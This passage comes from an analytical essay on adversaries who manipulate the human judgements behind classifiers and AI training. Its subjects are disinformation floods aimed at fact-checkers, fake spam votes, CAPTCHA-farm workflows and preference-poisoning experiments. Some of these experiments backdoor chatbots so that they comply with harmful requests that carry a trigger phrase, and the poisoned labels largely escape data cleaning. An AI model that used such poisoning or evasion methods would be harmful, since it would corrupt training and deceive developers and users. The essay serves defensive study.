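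Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. But the documents describe the aim as making problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Even if the removals were real, once Meta had cleaned up the results of particular searches, those results no longer showed how many scams remained elsewhere. An honest judge with accurate information about every ad in the sample could have reached the wrong conclusion about the platform.

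### Operation Overload

Fact-checkers decide what to investigate, but they rely on tips, which adversaries can also send. From August 2023, supposed concerned citizens emailed newsrooms and fact-checking organizations with subject lines such as "Please check". *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024) traced the emails to a coordinated pro-Russian campaign. The activist group Antibot4Navalny and the news agency AFP had already exposed part of the campaign in January 2024, under the name Matryoshka.

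The operators first posted a fake on Russian-language Telegram channels and then on websites aligned with the Kremlin. Next, accounts on X sent it to news outlets and fact-checkers, asking them to verify it. Emails linking to the earlier posts came last. A checker who followed the links might find the same story as a video with a broadcaster's logo, a screenshot of an article and a photograph of graffiti. One operation had placed all the copies, but the story seemed to be spreading by itself.

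The operators followed the news closely. Checkers received one image of graffiti showing the three-eyed fish from *The Simpsons* a few days after French media reported on the water quality of the Seine, where Olympic swimmers were due to compete. The emails arrived from Monday to Friday and stopped for the long Ascension Day weekend.

By June 2024, the operation had targeted more than 800 organizations with nearly 2,400 posts on X, according to *Operation Overload* (2024) by CheckFirst, a Finnish organization that led the investigation with Reset Tech. CheckFirst had also collected more than 200 emails and over 250 articles that debunked or mentioned the fakes. The full report explains that these articles concerned a sample of only about 50 fakes, or about five articles per fake, and included news coverage of the debunks as well as the debunks themselves. Atanasova and colleagues thought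 the total number of articles for all the fakes would be at least two or three times as high.

Some of these articles would probably have appeared without the emails. Ukrainian and other Eastern European organizations, which play a large part in catching false stories that start on Russian channels, were among the most active in debunking the fakes. So the figures measure how much work fact-checkers did on the operation's material, which is not quite the same as the work the operation caused.

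The operators' aims are also partly inferred. CheckFirst's view is that they wanted to waste fact-checkers' time and gain publicity from the debunks, which Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes as speculation. The evidence that they wanted publicity is fairly good. In February 2024, a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one of the emails with an assessment of its claims. The sender expressed trust in CORRECTIV's judgement and asked whether as many people as possible could see its work. Someone who wanted readers to believe the story would have little reason to want the debunk widely read, unless they welcomed any attention.

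In 2024 the campaign turned to the US presidential election, and CheckFirst reported that it had added fake TikTok videos and magazine covers over the summer. By mid-2025, CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* update had recorded over 700 emails and nearly 600 pieces of content since September 2024, up from the just over 250 pieces that the first report counted between August 2023 and April 2024. Much of the newer material was AI-generated or deceptively edited, and it used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions.

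In 2026 the operators turned to a series of elections. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Smirnova and Meyer, 2026) documented 141 different videos about Germany's state and local elections between June 30 and August 28. The videos falsely accused 53 politicians of offences such as murder, corruption and fraud. In the United States, Antibot4Navalny's Bot Blocker project warned in early September about videos in which celebrities seemed to urge people not to vote for Democrats. *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) reported 16 such videos by mid-September and explained that the operators had altered the sound on real footage.

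Before Spain's election of November 29, the Matryoshka bot network circulated fake reports in the style of Reuters, AFP, *El País* and Euronews, according to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026). The reports blamed economic problems on support for Ukraine and claimed that elections would change nothing. Five days before the vote, Euronews' *Matryoshka* (2026) explained the campaign to readers, so the verification team at one of the impersonated outlets was now spending time on the campaign.

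### How checkers adapted

The emails seem to have worked best while they were new. In SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, a fact-checker at the Croatian organization Faktograf said the team took the first few for genuine inquiries, until suspicious attachments and links to Telegram groups appeared. A colleague in Montenegro regretted "every wasted minute" but said the emails had not disrupted the newsroom's work. Checkers compared notes, learned to recognize the repetitive wording and began to ignore the messages. According to SEE Check's account, from about early 2025, the operation was still active in Southeast Europe but no longer overloading anyone.

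This evidence comes from interviews with a few newsrooms, and nobody timed how long they spent on the emails before or after they recognized the manipulation. The newsrooms were also specialists with colleagues to warn them. The Faktograf checker worried more about journalists elsewhere who might not realize that someone was manipulating them.

The fakes usually failed with the public too. *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), examined accounts linked to the operation in the second quarter of 2025. X had removed 73% of the sampled posts, up from 20% in the previous quarter, and TikTok and Bluesky had removed over 90%. ISD found little sign that real users had engaged with the rest. ISD recommended reporting on the operation only if it engaged a notable number of real users, changed its tactics, or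 left patterns in large datasets that could help platforms and users detect its content. CheckFirst similarly urged journalists to be wary of reporting isolated fakes and to explain the wider campaign when they did.

One video was an exception. It falsely claimed that USAID, the US foreign aid agency, had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine. Accounts with no connection to the network reposted it, and it reached millions of people despite being debunked. ISD had identified 135 pieces of content in that part of its research, and one of its managers said that a single success in 100 videos would be enough for the operators. This amounts to best-of-n sampling by hand, with the public selecting the winner. If each fake independently had a 1 in 135 chance of success, 600 fakes would produce at least one success about 99% of the time. One success is very little evidence for that rate, but the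 calculation shows why a high failure rate need not discourage someone who can make fakes cheaply.

The 2026 campaigns fit the same pattern. ISD counted 269 posts about the German elections in 21 days. *An old dog with no new tricks* (ISD, 2026) describes recycled stories, basic production errors and limited direct reach unless media or other actors amplified the posts. German media reported extensively on the campaign after Antibot4Navalny supplied them with data, and the domestic intelligence service issued a warning. The coverage focused more on the campaign than on individual fakes, roughly as CheckFirst had recommended, but it still took up journalists' time.

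### Right verdicts on someone else's questions

Fact-checkers usually reached the right verdict on these fakes, reporting that the graffiti did not exist and that the broadcasters had not made the videos. Unlike Wen and colleagues' judges, who accepted wrong answers, the fact-checkers lost time correctly rejecting fakes that had been made for them to reject. Better training in spotting fakes would not have prevented this, and might have made each debunk more thorough and slower.

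The operators could also benefit from the verdict itself, even when it is accurate. Debunking a claim repeats it to people who had never heard it, and Atanasova and colleagues warn that repetition can make a falsehood feel true. They cite this as a known psychological effect and did not measure anyone's beliefs. They add that a cautious verdict such as "partially true" can give a misleading story some credibility.

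This matters more when there are few checkers. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, describes such organizations around the world as "under pressure as never before" and warns that many may not survive. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* discusses Meta's decision to replace its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. Atanasova and colleagues also found that checkers duplicated one another's work, publishing dozens of articles about some of the fakes.

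Platforms' rules for fact-checkers can also shape the collection of verdicts, even when nobody is trying to deceive a checker. *When politicians make claims, we are journalists* (2026) reports interviews with and a survey of fact-checkers in the European Union about platform partnership rules that restrict the rating of politicians' claims.

One way for fact-checkers to resist capture is to use an explicit rule for choosing which claims to check. Cunliffe-Jones (2026) proposes assessing how likely a false claim is to cause a specific harm, using earlier research, the nature of the claim, its audience's response and the context. Operation Overload's fakes might score low on such a test because so few real people responded to them. But the operators can manipulate signs of public response. During the US campaign, their videos reached as many as 200,000 views in the first hour, then the count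 stopped rising, and almost nobody liked or reposted them, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized by Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026). A checker who ranked claims by views would have put these videos near the top, but comparing views with reposts would have revealed the mismatch.

### What a skewed choice of items teaches a classifier

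The investigations of Operation Overload counted emails, posts and articles, but did not test a classifier trained on the verdicts. We can still work out what such a classifier would learn if every verdict were right and an adversary had influenced only which items were judged.

Let x be everything that the classifier can see about an item, such as a video's logo, wording and topic. Let s be the chance that a checker selects the item. Among the selected items,

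odds of being fake = (true odds of being fake, given x) · s(fake, x) / s(genuine, x)

If fakes and genuine items with the same features are equally likely to be selected, the last fraction is one and the odds are correct. An adversary who changed only which topics checkers covered would not change these odds. If fakes are more likely to be selected, the classifier will overestimate how often items with those features are fake.

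Suppose one in every 1,000 videos with the Euronews logo is fake, and a fake is 1,000 times more likely than a genuine video to be selected for checking, because operators send checkers many of the fakes while hardly anyone asks them to verify a genuine Euronews report. The selected videos would then contain 1,000 fakes for every 999 genuine ones, and the classifier would learn that a video with this logo has about a 50% chance of being fake. If it relied on this figure, it would suppress much real journalism. Nelson and colleagues' spam attack did similar damage by using correctly labelled spam to train a filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

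This isn't strictly an attack on the judge by the first section's test. A perfect copy of the checkers would recognize a genuine Euronews report, even though nobody has ever sent them one. Cloaking counts as an attack, because a reviewer shown the harmless page would approve it every time. Overwork also counts if it makes reviewers' verdicts worse, but not if it only leaves items unreviewed.

The fakes also crowd out other items. If checkers can complete 100 checks a month and 60 go to one operation, 40 remain for everything else. Random error in an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the error in what the classifier estimates from those other claims is about 58% larger than it would be with all 100 checks. Duplicated work adds to the imbalance, because if 30 organizations debunk the same video and the developer treats each article as a separate example, a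 single fake counts 30 times.

Testing the classifier on verdicts held back from training won't reveal any of this, because those items came through the same queue. A developer who knows how much more likely fakes were to be selected can correct the odds by giving each fake proportionally less weight. In the Euronews example, each fake would get one thousandth the weight of a genuine video. Reweighting can't correct for kinds of items that never reach a checker, because the training data contains no examples of them.

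A random sample of videos would show how common fakes are, but checking it would use up scarce attention. If one video in 1,000 is fake, checkers would have to examine 1,000 on average to find one, and a classifier needs far more than one example to learn what fakes look like. The operation's own submissions are a much better source of examples. A developer could therefore train the classifier on what arrives in the inbox and use a small random sample to estimate how common fakes are, as long as checkers record with each verdict how the video reached them.

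## Adversaries who supply the judgements: false spam reports, CAPTCHA farms and poisoned preferences

The fact-checkers who received Operation Overload's emails still reached their own verdicts. An adversary can also supply the verdicts, by joining the judges, paying one of them, or taking over an honest judge's account. Giving judges more time or better information won't help then, because whoever provides the label is already giving the answer they want. The damage depends on how many labels the adversary can supply, on which items, and on whether anyone can tell them from honest ones.

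### Spammers who vote on spam

Gmail users can mark genuine messages in their spam folder as "not spam", but spammers with Gmail accounts can mark spam the same way. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam", hoping to shift the filter's learned boundary between spam and genuine mail. Google saw at least four such large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't report whether any of them changed which messages Gmail delivered.

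*The War Against Spam*, an earlier account of Gmail's defences by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, helps explain why spammers thought this worth trying. Gmail gave each source of mail, such as a domain or an internet address, a reputation score based partly on automatic classification and partly on users' clicks on the two report buttons. It sent mail from sources with very low scores straight to spam. But many users rarely or never clicked the buttons, and a large number hardly ever looked in their spam folders.

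When few honest people vote, a small group can outvote them. Suppose a spam campaign reaches 100,000 people and 2% of them report it, which gives the filter 2,000 correct labels. If the spammer also sends the message to 3,000 accounts they control and marks it "not spam" from each, they supply 60% of the labels with less than 3% of the accounts that received it. A filter that simply counted votes would learn to deliver the message.

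Unreported spam can also mislead the filter. Taylor and colleagues point out that if fewer than half of recipients report a new kind of spam, a careless choice of training examples could leave most of it labelled as legitimate mail. Google used several rules of thumb to avoid this. Bursztein also recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group can supply, and comparing each new classifier with the previous one before relying on it.

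### False reports against honest people

Adversaries also use feedback to get legitimate content penalized. In 2017, according to Bursztein, a group of users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores to try to lower its ranking. Bursztein also shows a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. Other attackers want revenge or want to cover their tracks. As with the Gmail campaigns, Bursztein describes what the attackers tried to do but not how much the rankings changed.

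A one-star app rating is harder to refute than a false spam report. A reviewer can open a message and see whether it's a scam, but can't show that a stranger who gave an app one star actually likes it. Since the app store can't prove ratings wrong, it has to decide whether the people leaving them are genuine. Developers who collect preferences between chatbot answers have much the same problem.

Fake praise can do damage too. Bursztein says Google saw countless cases in which attackers artificially boosted legitimate content, either to hide their own activity or to get innocent people punished. If a platform assumes that the owner of a photo must have bought its fake likes, attackers can easily harm the owner by buying fake likes for the photo.

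The effect of false reports on a classifier depends on how the platform uses them. If each report becomes a label, a thousand false reports train the classifier to treat legitimate content as abusive. If a report only sends the item to a reviewer, an honest reviewer can reject the report and label the item correctly, but checking it still takes time. A thousand reports about one post may need only one review, but a thousand reports about different posts need a thousand reviews, which take 50 hours at three minutes each.

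Bursztein advises platforms not to penalize anyone based on feedback alone, and to check first whether the feedback is authentic. Checking protects the targets of false reports but adds to the workload, and backlogs like Meta's leave real scams online for longer.

### How a CAPTCHA farm works

A spammer who wants thousands of votes needs thousands of accounts. Many sites try to prevent this with a CAPTCHA, a test that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for software. Taylor and colleagues found that spammers got past these tests by having people solve them. Some were paid, while others were trying to reach other, often dubious, content and didn't know whom they were helping.

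Commercial CAPTCHA farms solve tests for spammers as a routine service. When a spammer's program meets a test while registering an account, it sends the details to the farm. A worker elsewhere solves the test, and the test's provider issues a token, a short-lived code confirming that the visitor passed. The farm sends the token back, and the program submits it with the registration form. Paul, Hossen and Hei (2026) explain in *ThermoCAPTCHA* that this works because existing systems don't tie the token to the device that asked for it.

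CAPTCHA-solving services have been cheap for a long time. *Typer vs. CAPTCHA* (Zhang, Hei and Wang, 2019), drawing on a 2010 study by Marti Motoyama and co-authors, put the usual price below $1 per thousand tests. Paul and colleagues (2026) report a stable range of $1 to $4 per thousand for services that handle newer tests, which also analyse a visitor's behaviour. At that price, one solve for each of the 3,000 accounts in the Gmail example would cost $3 to $12 in total.

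Those accounts would cost more than that in practice, because a site may also ask for a phone number or limit registrations from one internet address. But these extra expenses are also small. Bursztein describes busy black markets in accounts and addresses, and Zhang and colleagues describe online services that receive verification texts for customers.

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested five CAPTCHA-solving services in *How Secure is Your Website?*, sending each type of CAPTCHA once every five minutes for a day. Success rates reached 90% in most cases, and image CAPTCHAs usually took 20 to 40 seconds. The services charged $0.40 to $1.39 per thousand for distorted text, the older kind of CAPTCHA, whose price had changed little since 2010. Most charged about $2 to $3 per thousand for newer kinds.

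Little of this money reaches the workers. One service, 2Captcha, reported paying them $0.26 per thousand correctly solved text CAPTCHAs and $1 per thousand correctly solved image CAPTCHAs. At 20 seconds each, a thousand image CAPTCHAs take about five and a half hours, so the pay is about 18 cents an hour. Workers may earn somewhat more than this, because the 20 seconds may include waiting for a free worker or for the page to load.

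### Software that passes as a person

Software has also become good at these tests. Hossen and Hei (2021), in *A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System*, built a program that solved 259 of 270 image tests (95.93%) in about 19 seconds each. It used no graphics processor and only 2 GB of memory. Two years later, CapSolver, one of the five services that Jin and colleagues tested, advertised that it used only AI. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on most kinds of test and was the cheapest service, at $0.40 to $2 per thousand tests.

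In 2026, Paul and colleagues described distorted text as easily defeated and image puzzles as increasingly vulnerable. Machine-learning models had also begun to imitate the mouse movements and timing that newer tests check. Passing a CAPTCHA is therefore weak evidence that a person was involved. Farms still have customers, probably because people can solve a new kind of puzzle before anyone has trained a model on it.

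Zhang and colleagues argue that better puzzles can't keep out hired solvers, because CAPTCHAs are meant to tell people from machines and the solvers are people. They propose building part of the user's password into the test, so that an attacker would have to reveal it to the solver. This makes sense against someone breaking into a stolen account. It looks weaker against fake accounts, where the attacker invented the password and loses little by sharing it, although Zhang and colleagues say their method covers those too.

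Paul and colleagues propose using a thermal camera to detect a living person, along with a token that works only on the device that requested it. This would stop a farm from forwarding tokens, but it wouldn't stop someone hired to open accounts on their own computer and click "not spam", because neither check shows whom the person works for.

### When the CAPTCHA answer is a label

Some CAPTCHAs also use their visitors as labelers. Google's original reCAPTCHA showed two words, one with a known reading and one from a scanned text that software had failed to read. A visitor passed by typing the known word correctly, and the system accepted a reading of the unknown word once enough visitors agreed on it. Hossen and Hei say hCaptcha, a later service, was designed mainly to label machine-learning datasets for companies. Visitors choose the images that match a description, and hCaptcha pays the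 website's owner for each test solved.

Agreement between visitors protects well against independent mistakes. If each visitor has a 5% chance of giving a particular wrong answer, three visitors will all give it about once in 8,000 times. Agreement works less well against people who coordinate. If 30% of answers come from a group that has agreed to give the same wrong answer, three randomly chosen answers will all come from that group about once in 37 times.

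CAPTCHA farms rely on the same defence. Jin and colleagues found that two farms sold a "100% accuracy" service, which sent each test to several workers and compared their answers. The workers had no reason to settle on the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would catch most mistakes.

hCaptcha did not insist on perfect answers. When Hossen and Hei solved single-screen tests by hand, they passed 73.5% of the time with all the right images and up to one wrong one, and 71.5% of the time when they left out a right one. The service may have been making allowances for blurry pictures, or it may not have known every answer, since it was still collecting labels. In either case, a visitor could pass the test while giving a false label. Hossen and Hei did not examine the datasets built from the answers, so we can't tell whether such mistakes reached a trained model.

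Their program is a simpler threat to the labels. Its image classifier, trained on a public collection of pictures, was right about 88% of the time on test images. Any mistakes in the labels it gave hCaptcha would have counted as human judgements. The payments also created an incentive for fraud, because a site owner could have run such a program on their own pages and collected money for labels no person had given. Hossen and Hei showed that this was technically feasible by registering 369 of 400 fake accounts on their own site, but they did not report anyone doing it for profit.

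### How few preference labels an attacker needs

Attacks on the comparisons used to train chatbots are known mainly from experiments. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that an attacker could sign up as an annotator, bribe existing annotators, or infect a user's device with malware that submits comparisons in the user's name. Researchers have mostly skipped the break-in and changed the dataset directly, to see what a successful attacker could achieve.

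| System attacked | What the attacker can do | Share of data | Outcome | Defences tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for a chatbot (2024) | See all comparisons and flip selected labels | 0.3% | 100% success in raising or lowering a chosen answer | Three kinds of data cleaning or randomization, none effective |
| Chatbots trained with DPO (2025) | See all comparisons and flip selected labels | 3.5–4.6% | Answers 27–127% longer | None |
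| Image generators (2025) | Submit altered images for honest people to label | 2% | Unrequested feature in up to 96.88% of images | Data and output filters, mostly ineffective |
| Chatbot trained in two stages, the second with DPO (2026) | Alter example answers and flip preferences | 0.5% of refusal examples, 1% of preferences | Harmful answers to 100% of prompts with a trigger phrase | None |
| Chatbot trained with PPO (2026) | Flip preferences only | Up to 5% | Almost no effect | None |

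The most striking result, 0.3%, comes from conditions unusually favourable to the attacker. Wu and colleagues used a dataset of about 30,000 comparisons, so 0.3% is about 90 labels. The attack succeeded if the reward model ranked one chosen answer where the attacker wanted it. The dataset repeated the same prompts and answers many times, so a few flipped labels could outweigh most of the evidence about that answer. They also ran the language-model experiment only once because it needed so much computing.

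The effect carried over to a trained chatbot, although the attack needed more labels. Without poisoning, the chatbot chose the attacker's answer to a prompt less than 1% of the time. This rose to 93% after RLHF with 1% of labels flipped, and to 99% with 5% flipped. Other systems were harder to attack. Full success against a recommendation system required flipping 5% of labels, and in two of three simulated-robot tasks, flipping 10% promoted the chosen behaviour only slightly more than half the time.

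Accuracy on held-out comparisons barely fell in any of these systems, so a developer who checked only that number would have seen little sign of the attack.

### Which labels a corrupt annotator can reach

Wu and colleagues note that only 70 people labelled the roughly 330,000 question-answer pairs in a larger version of their dataset, so four malicious annotators could corrupt nearly 6% of it. Although that is about 19 times the 0.3% in the main experiment, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the attacker in the experiment could pick the most useful labels from the whole dataset, while an annotator can only change the labels on comparisons they are given. If the 90 useful comparisons were divided at random among 70 people, four of them would receive about five between them.

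Wu and colleagues used simulated robots and Atari games to test attackers who could see and change only part of the data. The attacks' success declined fairly slowly as the attacker's share of the data shrank. The researchers did not repeat this test with the language model, where the attack depended on a small group of similar answers.

There is also a mathematical reason not to rely on the useful comparisons being scattered. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, study an annotator who can change labels but not the answers being compared. They begin with a reward model that describes each answer by a fixed list of n numbers, its features, and learns a weight for each. For comparison i, let d_i be the difference between the two answers' features and θ_i the share of judges who prefer the first. The weights w that best fit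 the Bradley–Terry model satisfy

Σ θ_i · d_i = Σ σ(w · d_i) · d_i

The labels appear only as a sum on the left. Any two sets of labels with the same sum therefore produce the same reward model. When there are many more comparisons than features, many sets of labels have the same sum, so an attacker who can't change one label may get the same effect by changing others.

Kusaka and colleagues used this redundancy to reduce the number of labels an existing attack needs to flip. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the original attack, which trains a chatbot to give longer answers, which cost more to produce, without harming its safety training. Starting from a version that flipped 5% of labels, Kusaka and colleagues needed 8–13% fewer flips on a dataset of 73,907 comparisons and 20–30% fewer on one of 160,800. The chatbots still gave longer answers, though on the larger dataset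 the effect was weaker than before. The method did not reduce the number of flips on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, where most of the models had more features than there were comparisons.

Collecting more data helps less against an attacker who controls a fixed share of the labels, because a larger dataset gives that attacker more redundancy to exploit. Features that capture more detail make the attack harder, at least when they stay fixed during training. Kusaka and colleagues gave their attacker access to the whole dataset, so they did not show how well an annotator who sees only their own assignments could carry out the attack.

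Developers can rule some attacks out with Yang and colleagues' lower limit on the number of flips. In their simple DPO policies, an attacker who wants to reach a target policy exactly must flip at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

labels, where g is the gradient of the clean training objective at the target policy and ‖g‖ is its length. A developer who knows that an untrusted annotator will supply at most K labels can conclude that any target with ‖g‖ greater than 2βK is out of that annotator's reach. This guarantee doesn't extend directly to full-sized language models, where the effect of a flip changes during training.

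### Attacks that need something to amplify

The near-zero result for PPO in the table and Wu and colleagues' 93% come from attacks with different goals, so they need not conflict. Wu and colleagues wanted the chatbot to choose one particular answer. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted it to comply with any harmful request that contained a trigger phrase and refuse harmful requests without one. A chatbot that has learned to refuse will rarely comply during training, so a corrupted reward model has few harmful answers to reward.

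The image-generator experiments support this explanation. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried to add unrequested features to images, such as strawberries whenever a prompt mentioned fruit. In one model, the share of fruit images with strawberries rose from 6.25% to 96.88%. But before the attack, the same model drew no cats in a flat anime style in 256 attempts, and reinforcement learning with a poisoned reward model raised the share to only 1.95%. KL-regularized training multiplies the original policy's probabilities, so an output whose probability starts near zero needs a very large reward to become common.

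DPO learns directly from the answers in the dataset, so it doesn't depend on what the policy produces during training. In the anime test, it reached 15.62%. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, flipping 1.5% of preferences was enough for 92.8% success with DPO, with no help from the earlier stage.

An attacker can also plant the behaviour before preference training. Sanderson and colleagues did this by altering some of the example answers that the chatbot first learns to imitate. When they used this attack alone, training on clean preferences brought its success rate back down to nearly zero. But when they altered 0.5% of the examples of refusals, or about 22 of 4,500, and also flipped 1% of preferences, DPO produced a chatbot that complied with every harmful request containing the trigger. With PPO, neither attack worked alone, but the two together worked on the larger models, though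 not on the smallest.

Developers who test each stage separately could therefore miss the danger. In a project like the one by Ouyang and colleagues, where contractors both wrote example answers and ranked outputs, one corrupt contractor could work on both stages. Two attackers who don't know of each other are less of a threat. When Sanderson and colleagues gave the stages different triggers, the earlier stage's trigger had only a small effect after DPO and no measurable effect after PPO.

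### Why cleaning the data caught so little

Most of the defences in these experiments look for unusual data, but a flipped preference may not stand out, since it could be someone's uncommon opinion. Wu and colleagues argue that even a person reading the comparisons couldn't reliably identify the false ones. They tried removing outliers, removing the comparisons that the model fitted worst, and adding randomness to training with a method called ALIBI. None had much effect on the language-model attack. ALIBI helped most with recommendations, where it cut the success of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60% when a tenth of the data was poisoned.

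Duan and colleagues made detection even harder by leaving the labelling to honest people. They altered good images so slightly that the images still looked normal to people, but the reward model's image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers, represented them as containing the unwanted feature. They then paired each altered image with a worse one. In a small blind study, the majority of three annotators chose the altered image in 91.67% of 120 pairs and flagged fewer than 1% as suspicious. New annotators asked to check the labels would therefore have confirmed nearly all of them.

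By the first section's test, this attack targets the reward model, not the judge, because a perfect copy of the annotators would see an ordinary picture. It resembles the hidden attachment that fooled Gmail's filter. The attacker must know which image encoder the developer uses and get images into the labelling queue. Duan and colleagues say they assume access to the workforce but can't verify it.

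The best of their six statistical detectors caught 23.8% of the poisoned pairs when set to discard 5% of the clean ones. With 44,900 clean pairs and about 900 poisoned ones, a developer would throw away some 2,200 clean pairs to remove about 210 poisoned ones. Filtering the finished model's images worked against only one of the attackers' six goals, which was to add blood to pictures of traffic accidents. That filter also rejected three quarters of all accident images.

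### Cheating for pay and sabotage

In the documented cases of fraud by paid judges, the workers want the fee for less effort and don't care which answer wins. Wen and colleagues, for example, dropped students for apparently pasting in ChatGPT's verdicts. A saboteur, by contrast, wants a particular answer to win, and may do the rest of the work well to avoid losing the job.

The difference in motive matters for training because occasional random clicking only weakens a preference, as the random flips did in the earlier worked example. Wu and colleagues' attacker, however, reversed a ranking by flipping a few chosen labels.

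Pasting in a chatbot's verdicts is probably worse than clicking at random, even though it may produce more correct labels. Workers who separately consult the same chatbot will make the same mistakes, and their agreement will look like confirmation. If a policy has learned to fool AI judges, the workers who were supposed to catch its tricks could then approve them. Wen and colleagues did not measure this effect, because they removed the workers they suspected of using chatbots.

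Screening is better at catching cheats than saboteurs. A worker who clicks at random disagrees with colleagues on all kinds of items, but one who flips 2% of their labels and does the rest carefully hardly stands out. Even the well-trained labelers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project often disagreed with the researchers, so an extra two percentage points of disagreement would be easy to miss.

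Paying for accuracy has a similar limitation. Wen and colleagues paid an extra $1.50 for each correct verdict on a reading question, which gives a lazy judge a reason to try harder. But an outsider could replace the bonuses lost on 90 wrong verdicts for $135, plus whatever the judge wanted for the risk of being caught. None of the poisoning experiments involved a real bribe or infiltrator, and Wu and colleagues call the practical exploitation of such attacks an open research question.

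## Rotating labelers and capping each one's share

A corrupt judge does the most harm when they can count on seeing the items an adversary cares about. Rotation makes this harder by changing who judges what. Developers can move judges to a different kind of item every few weeks, draw the judge for each item at random, or replace the whole pool with new people. A cap instead limits how much of the training data one judge can supply, without changing which items that judge sees.

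Rotating labelers is meant to hinder adversaries who need to know, reach or study particular judges. It breaks the link between those judges and the items they label, so an adversary has to corrupt or study more people to get the same result. This reasoning doesn't apply to outputs that look right to most people, because those can fool judges the adversary knows nothing about.

### New judges with the same weakness

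Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible judges could explain their results. They compared each judge's error rate on the model's answers before and after the model's training. On the reading questions, the rate rose for 71% of judges with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one. On the programs, it rose for 90%. If training had made no difference on average, changes this large would be unlikely (p = 0.003 in both reading settings and 0.049 for the programs).

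The reading judges were also new to the policy, whose reward models had learned from people in an earlier study and from visitors to Chatbot Arena. The experiment therefore already resembled replacing the whole pool of labelers. These judges accepted 65.1% of the policy's wrong answers after it was trained with the task-specific reward model, so a wrong answer sent to another judge from the same population would have the same chance of approval.

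If a developer keeps only the judges whose error rates didn't rise, some of them may just have been lucky. Wen and colleagues did not study how judges of different ability compare. Replacing judges can also lose what they have learned about an adversary. The fact-checkers in Croatia and Montenegro coped with Operation Overload because they came to recognize its emails, which a newcomer would have had to learn to do from scratch.

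### When the adversary needs a particular person

Rotation should help more against bribery and collusion, because a bribed judge is useful only if they label the items the briber wants to influence. Suppose the developer draws one judge at random from a pool of 70 to label each item. Someone who has bribed one judge then has a 1 in 70 chance of controlling the label on a particular item, and would have to bribe 35 judges for an even chance.

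Random assignment also helps protect whole categories of items from a few corrupt judges. If four of the 70 judges are corrupt and everyone does equal work, they supply about 5.7% of the labels. Suppose comparisons that mention a certain brand make up 5% of the data. If judges can pick their own items, the four could label all of these comparisons. Under random assignment, they would label only about 5.7% of them, and honest judges would label the rest.

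Their share of the whole dataset is still 5.7%, so random assignment protects less against an attack that can use almost any comparison. For example, an annotator who wants a chatbot to write longer answers will find that one answer is longer than the other in nearly every pair.

A fraudster who learns that one moderator never clicks on links can exploit this only by getting items to that moderator. Random assignment prevents fraudsters from choosing their reviewer, but they may be able to submit the same advertisement repeatedly. If one moderator in ten never clicks on links, seven independently assigned submissions have a 52% chance of reaching at least one of them. The platform can prevent this by sending resubmitted items back to the reviewer who rejected them.

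### Random assignment in peer review

Few studies appear to have directly tested rotating the people who label data for AI. The nearest evidence on random assignment comes from scientific conferences, where reviewers say which papers they would like to review. A dishonest reviewer can ask for a friend's paper to praise it, or a rival's to block it.

Conference software usually gives each pairing of a reviewer and a paper a similarity score, based on the reviewer's past work and requests, and picks the assignment with the highest total. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, choose probabilities instead. If S_rp is the score for reviewer r and paper p, and F_rp is the chance that r gets p, their method maximizes

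Σ S_rp · F_rp, with every F_rp ≤ q

while giving each paper enough reviewers and no reviewer too many papers. It then draws an actual assignment with those probabilities. However a reviewer manipulates their score, their chance of getting the paper they want cannot exceed q.

Jecmen and colleagues tested this on data reconstructed from a 2018 machine-learning conference with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. With q set at 50%, the assignment kept 90.8% of the best possible total similarity. They also simulated one malicious reviewer among honest ones. Under the usual method, the reviewer with the eighth-best text match for a paper never got it without asking, but could guarantee getting it by manipulating their requests. Random assignment kept that reviewer's chance at or below one half.

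These results show that the method limits who gets which paper, but they don't show how much fraud it prevents. Jecmen and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this at a real conference, because nobody knows which reviewers cheated. The method also doesn't stop reviewers from making deals after they receive their papers.

A 50% limit is loose because only a few people may be qualified to review a specialized paper. Labelers who compare everyday chatbot answers are more interchangeable, so a developer could spread those items across the whole pool with little loss of quality. Medical or legal answers are more like conference papers, and if only three judges are qualified, each will still see a third of the items.

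In a later simulation in *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026), random assignment cut the success rate of the strongest form of collusion from 67.3% to 31.1%, while honest reviewers kept 96.8% of their match quality. A rule that only stopped pairs of reviewers from judging each other's papers lowered the collusion's success rate only to 66.5%.

Xing and Brian also argue that random assignment makes it hard for colluders to trust one another. A partner who never gets the agreed paper may have broken the deal or just been unlucky. They recommend that conferences publish the limit on each pairing, so that colluders know a missed assignment is weak evidence of a broken deal. Someone bribing a labeler would have a similar problem if the labeler said the right items never came up.

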